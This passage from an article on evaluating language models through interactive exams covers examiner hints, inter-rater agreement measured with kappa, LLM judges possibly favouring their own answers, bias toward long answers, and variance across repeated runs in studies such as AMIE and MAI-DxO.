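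The practical advice for examiners still holds despite these objections. A definition is weak evidence that a model can use a concept, so an exam should mark definition and use separately, as Cohen and Lane's did. Even a few correct applications are not conclusive. When Mancoridis and colleagues required these as well as a definition, the models did only modestly better on ten further questions. Requiring all ten answers to be right would be a strict standard, since a candidate that is right 90 percent of the time would meet it only about once in three attempts. The percentage of correct answers is more informative than a verdict on whether the model has understood.

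### How far to trust the examiners

An examiner who answers questions can give hints by accident. In early trials of Microsoft's exam, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a candidate ordered a test that wasn't in the published case. This signaled to candidates that they were on the wrong track and discouraged sensible lines of inquiry that the original doctors hadn't followed. Nori and colleagues changed the Gatekeeper to invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without saying that it was invented. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given the diagnosis away.

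Examiners also differ in how strictly they mark. Tu and colleagues therefore had three specialists rate every case and used the median rating or the majority vote, so one harsh specialist could not decide the result. The same three specialists marked both AMIE and the doctor, so a strict panel lowered both scores.

To check their automatic Judge, Nori and colleagues had physicians independently mark 112 diagnoses, half from their best system and half from human doctors. They measured agreement between the Judge and the physicians with κ, which corrects for chance and is also used in PARADISE. κ was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors', with only five disagreements in total. The lower κ doesn't necessarily mean worse marking, because most of the system's diagnoses were right, and two markers who nearly always say "correct" will often agree by chance, which κ discounts.

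Kim and colleagues note that language models used as markers are known to tend to prefer their own answers. In Microsoft's 2025 experiments, o3 was both the Judge and the model behind the main version of MAI-DxO, so it could have been lenient. But in four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the Judge had been too strict. Five cases are too few to exclude a small bias, though they make a large one unlikely. The written marking guide and the Judge's knowledge of the right answer probably helped. Kim and colleagues' examiner was also the same model as its best candidate, so a second examiner from a different company would make that ranking easier to trust.

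Programs, like people, can give higher marks to answers because they are long and fluent. When a language model marked single answers to science questions, longer answers tended to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.37. Kim and colleagues found that this link weakened as the interview went on. Perhaps a long answer that leaves something out looks complete at first, but loses its advantage once the examiner asks about the missing part.

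Repeating an exam shows how much of the result is luck. Kim and colleagues ran their interviews five times. As the number of exchanges increased, scores varied less from run to run on the science questions but more on mathematics, where a comment from the examiner sometimes led a weak candidate to the answer and sometimes didn't. By the third attempt the standard deviation was about six percentage points. Llama led Qwen by seven points at that stage, so a single interview can't establish which of them is better. To check whether the actors mattered, the AMIE study staged 40 of the scenarios in laboratories in both Canada and India. AMIE and the doctors performed equally well in both places.

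Different candidates still answer different questions, since each follow-up depends on the previous answer. The medical exams use the same patient for every candidate but let the conversation vary, which is fair as long as they are also testing how well the candidate chooses questions. Kim and colleagues give every candidate the same reworded opening question and report follow-up marks separately for problems the candidate had solved and problems it had failed. They recommend using the follow-ups to find out why a model fails rather than to compare models' accuracy directly.
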